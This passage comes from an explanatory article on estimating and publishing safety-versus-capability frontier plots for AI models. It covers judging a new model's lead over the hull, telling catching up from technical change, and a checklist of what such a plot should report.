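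Claims about capability at a given level of safety need the same care. J is 23 points more capable than C, the most capable earlier model with a safety score of at least 86. That gap overstates the advance, because E has a capability of 50 and a safety score of 84, just below the cutoff. The hull reaches a safety score of 86 at a capability of 51.7, so J's gain over the hull is 6.3 points.

Even if more runs confirmed J's lead, they would not show that the true frontier had moved, because J might be the first model to reach a level that was attainable all along. J scores below 88.4, the upper bound at 58 for an outward-bending frontier. It scores 2 points above the other upper bound, the 84 that assumes E has no shortfall, but that gap is only 0.6 standard errors.

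Economists call the first possibility catching up and the second technical change. To tell them apart, a developer could train two versions of J to the same capability, one with its new safety method and one with the best older methods. If the version with the new method did clearly better on the same scenarios, that would be much stronger evidence that the frontier moved than J's position on a chart. The evidence would be stronger still if independent developers got similar gains from the method.

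An evaluator with hundreds of models can look for a shift without such an experiment by counting how many later models exceed an old high-quantile curve. That doesn't work with eight old models and one new one, because the count can only be zero or one.

### What a published frontier plot should state

A reader should be able to redraw the curve and check any claim based on it. That requires the scores themselves, in a table or file, along with the following:

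- **The axes.** The plot should name the safety test and the capability index, with their versions, and say which edge the curve follows and whether safety is in percentages or log-odds.
- **The models.** Each point needs a developer, a release date, an effort setting and a description of any outside safeguards. The publisher should also list models that it tested but left out, and explain why.
- **The noise.** Readers need the number of runs and distinct scenarios behind each score, and error bars for both axes.
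- **The estimator.** This includes any settings, such as a quantile or a bandwidth, and the date on which the analyst chose them. If the curve includes a correction for noise, the uncorrected envelope should appear beside it.
- **The supports.** The plot should show which models hold the curve up and how far it falls without each developer's models.
- **The limits.** Gaps should have a range instead of a single line, and the curve should stop at the most capable model.
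- **The claim.** For a new model, the publisher should give its lead over the curve drawn without it, the standard error of that lead and the number of candidates tested.

Ren and colleagues also recommend reporting the correlation between the safety test and general capability. They regard anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks in their set correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. If the correlation is high and positive, what looks like a gain in safety may be a gain in capability. In the eight-model example, the rank correlation is −0.93, so that confusion is unlikely.

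The most obvious sign of a bad plot is a smooth curve through a handful of points with no error bars. Another is a curve that continues past the last model, especially if the article quotes a value from that stretch. It is also suspicious if the new model sits exactly on the frontier, because the analyst probably included it in the fit. A plot of only one company's models can show that company's trade-off but not the frontier.

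Other signs are harder to find. The publisher may have changed its estimator or capability index since its last release without redrawing the old results. The new model may have had many more runs than its rivals, or a different version of the test. If an SFA report lists every model as fully efficient, the residuals probably had the wrong skewness, and the analyst should have said so. A narrow vertical axis can also make a lead look large. J's 6-point lead over G would fill most of a chart that ran from 79 to 87.
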